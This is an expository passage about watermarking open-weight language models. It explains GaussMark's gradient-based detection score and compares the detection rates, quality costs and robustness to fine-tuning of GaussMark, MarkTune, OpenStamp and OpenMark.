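To test a text *y* written in reply to a prompt *x*, the checker runs it through the original model and computes the gradient of its log-likelihood:

*g* = ∇<sub>θ</sub> log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)

The gradient shows how to change each weight to make this text more likely. The score measures how well the key points in that direction:

ψ = (ξ · *g*) / (σ ‖*g*‖)

Adding ξ to the weights makes some texts more likely and others less likely, and the marked model produces more of the texts that became more likely. When ξ is small, ξ · *g* approximates the change in a text's log-likelihood, so texts from the marked model tend to score above zero.

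Suppose there are only two weights, σ is 0.1, the key is (0.12, 0.05) and the gradient is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The score is (0.36 + 0.20) / (0.1 × 5) = 1.12. To flag only 1% of unmarked texts, the checker requires a score of at least 2.33, so it doesn't flag this text.

The threshold is valid for any text written without reference to the key, whether by a person or another model. The score of such a text follows a standard normal distribution, for the same reason that a random key matrix extracts random bits from an unmarked network. The guarantee fails if someone makes up the key after seeing the text, just as it fails for a key matrix made up after seeing the network.

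For small σ, the average score of a marked text is roughly σ‖*g*‖. Long texts have longer gradients, so they are easier to recognise. Predictable texts have short gradients, which makes them harder to recognise. Block and colleagues found that the answers of Phi3.5-Mini, a model trained to follow instructions, were less varied and harder to detect than those of Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

They put the noise in a single feed-forward matrix, which keeps the damage small and lets the checker score 1,000 tokens in under a second. On a set of school mathematics problems, the marked Llama model solved 61.1% and the unmarked one 63.0%, while the other two models did slightly better with the mark. All three differences are close to the measurement error. When another language model compared answers from the marked and unmarked Llama, it chose the marked model's answer 45% of the time. Repeated comparisons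 of the unmarked model with itself gave 46% to 54%, so the mark may slightly lower answer quality.

The standard test uses the prompt, which someone checking for a watermark rarely has. In experiments, removing or garbling the prompt changed the score little, and later work leaves the prompt out.

### Stronger marks at the same quality

A larger σ makes the text easier to detect but moves the model further from its trained weights. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, start with a small amount of noise and strengthen the signal by training. The model writes texts, the GaussMark score serves as the reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring texts more likely. The objective is

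average ψ − λ × quality loss

The usual quality loss keeps the trained model close to the original, but a stronger mark requires moving it away. With that loss, Zhao and colleagues saw no improvement over GaussMark. They instead penalise the model for predicting human text badly, or for departing from a larger model of the same family. The trained model can then differ greatly from the original as long as it still writes well.

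The measure of text quality was perplexity, which is low when a larger language model predicts the text well. On news articles continued by Llama2-7B, MarkTune raised the share of 200-token texts detected from 71.2% to 98.2%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Perplexity was 6.55 without a mark, 6.78 with GaussMark and 6.75 with MarkTune.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, edit only the last matrix of the model, which turns its internal state into a score for each token. They add the product of three smaller matrices to it:

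Δ*W* = *G* *S* *P*

*P* rearranges the internal state so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. *S* uses the result to choose among secret lists of favoured tokens, usually activating several partly rather than one fully, and *G* raises the scores of the tokens on those lists. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it tends to activate the same lists as the original. Removing *P* lowered detection after paraphrasing from 90.7% to 76.2% on Llama-2-7B.

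The OpenStamp detector computes how much more likely the text is under the marked model than under the original, averaged over its tokens. Typical values differ between human writers and other models, so no universal threshold has a known false alarm rate, and Bakshi and colleagues have to set the threshold from samples of unmarked text. This is a disadvantage compared with GaussMark when someone is accused of cheating.

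Both later methods beat GaussMark in their own researchers' tests. These are the shares of texts detected with 1% false alarms, all on Llama-2-7B:

| Later method | Test | GaussMark | Later method's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarkTune | Unaltered news text | 71.2% | 98.2% |
| MarkTune | Light paraphrase | 24.0% | 83.6% |
| MarkTune | Heavy paraphrase | 6.0% | 27.0% |
| OpenStamp | Unaltered news text | 84.6% | 99.8% |
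| OpenStamp | Paraphrase by a language model | 55.0% | 90.7% |
| OpenStamp | Model quantised to 4 bits | 85.4% | 100% |

GaussMark's result on unaltered text differs by 13 points between the two studies, although both used the same model and 200-token texts. Its noise needs careful tuning, and researchers comparing it with their own method may not find the best setting. It is therefore still unclear how MarkTune and OpenStamp compare.

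### Training the model and the detector together

Another approach trains a model (the student) to imitate a copy of itself (the teacher) that favours secret tokens. When Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B this way for *OpenMarkX*, the student used the favoured tokens less consistently than the teacher, but the detector still tested for the teacher's exact rule. Detection fell from 0.99 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

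Their method, OpenMark, makes the rule trainable as well. A small network reads the last ten words and gives every possible next token a score between −1 and 1. The teacher favours tokens with high scores, the student learns to imitate the teacher, and the small network adapts to whatever pattern the student can learn. Extra terms in the loss keep the small network from settling on the trivial solution of scoring every token zero. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in the text.

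OpenMark also aims to make the mark survive later changes to the model's weights. During training, it uses text that avoids the favoured tokens to estimate which small change to the weights would do most to erase the mark. It then penalises the model for being sensitive to that change.

The marked Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 4.2, against 3.6 without a mark. Among the earlier methods in the comparison, the lowest was 4.9. These are the shares of texts detected with 1% false alarms:

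| Change to the marked model | OpenMark | Best of the earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| 8-bit quantisation (INT8) | 77% | 84% |
| 4-bit quantisation (HQQ) | 91% | 83% |
| Pruning half the weights (Wanda) | 84% | 80% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked model | 28% | 14% |
| 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 43% | 22% |
| 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 17% | 8% |

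OpenMark roughly doubles the share of texts that can be detected after merging or fine-tuning, but most still go undetected. Merging with the unmarked model is a harsh test, since few users would have that model if the developer kept it private. Fine-tuning is the more serious weakness because it is so common.

The mark also reduced accuracy more when a model worked as an agent, answering questions after a series of intermediate steps. In this use, the accuracy of the marked Llama-3.1-8B was 8.4% lower than that of the unmarked version. On four ordinary benchmarks with Llama-3-8B, the largest drop was less than half a percentage point.

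### Fine-tuning remains the main threat

Gloaguen and colleagues found the same weakness in GaussMark and several other text marks. They used a looser threshold with 5% false alarms and 100 texts per test, so small differences mean little. GaussMark's detection rate on Llama2-7B was 99% at first, between 95% and 97% after 4-bit quantisation, and at least 91% after pruning half the weights. It fell to 68% after an equal merge with the unmarked model, and to 29% after 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text.

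A mark fades fastest in the kind of text used for fine-tuning. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on instructions and answers, OpenStamp still detected every news text but only 69.9% of the answers to instructions. GaussMark detected 77.5% of the news texts and 30.1% of the answers. The lower figures are more relevant because most people use a fine-tuned model for the task it was tuned on.

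OpenStamp's mark sits in one known matrix, so a user might try to remove the mark by replacing that matrix. Bakshi and colleagues reset the matrix to random values and retrained it on 800 million tokens. Perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model, so this is a poor way to remove the mark. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on only about 60 million tokens weakened the mark, although OpenStamp lasted longer than the other methods tested.

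Longer training on marked text may help the mark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, to produce marked text. One version learned the mark from about 40 million tokens, and another, trained from scratch, from about 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detection rate was 48% for the first version and 91% for the second, with 1% false alarms. The gap was much smaller on general web text, at 47% and 57%. A developer could in principle mark a large model throughout its original training, but none of these studies tested this.

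A weak text mark can still help an owner who suspects a whole service rather than a single text. After the longest fine-tuning of OpenMark, 17% of the model's texts triggered the detector, so a sample of 100 should contain about 17 such texts. For an unmarked model, fewer than one sample in a million would contain ten or more, if the texts are independent and the 1% false alarm rate is accurate.

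Such a result would not prove that the service runs the owner's weights, because text marks can pass to another model through training on the text. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked model to imitate one marked with MarkTune, and the imitator inherited most of the signal. Fernandez's thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), also studies how to detect marks in models fine-tuned on marked text. Such detection is useful to an owner who suspects imitation, which a weight watermark cannot reveal.

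### Use in practice

Closed services already use text marks on a large scale, and Gloaguen and colleagues cite Google's SynthID as an example. For open weights, Bakshi and colleagues have published their code and marked versions of four popular models, and they urge developers to mark their own models before release. The four marked models serve mainly as demonstrations, because the original weights are public and anyone who objects to the mark can download the unmarked version.

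Companies have helped research weight marks. Fernandez and colleagues worked partly at Meta, which developed the LLaMA models they tested, and the 2025 invariant-based scheme comes from Lenovo. Both papers report experiments but no use in a released product. A developer that marked its weights would have good reason not to disclose it, so the lack of an announcement would be little evidence of whether a model is marked.

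The way a developer distributes a model largely determines which kind of mark is useful. A company that gives each licensee a private copy can use functional invariants to trace a leak, because each copy has a separate message and the company keeps the original private. A developer that publishes a single file has no leaker to trace, but it may still want to recognise text from the model. Fernandez notes that new regulations in several countries call for watermarks to make AI-generated content traceable. A developer that publishes its weights has to add the mark before the first release, since it can't recall unmarked weights that people have already downloaded.
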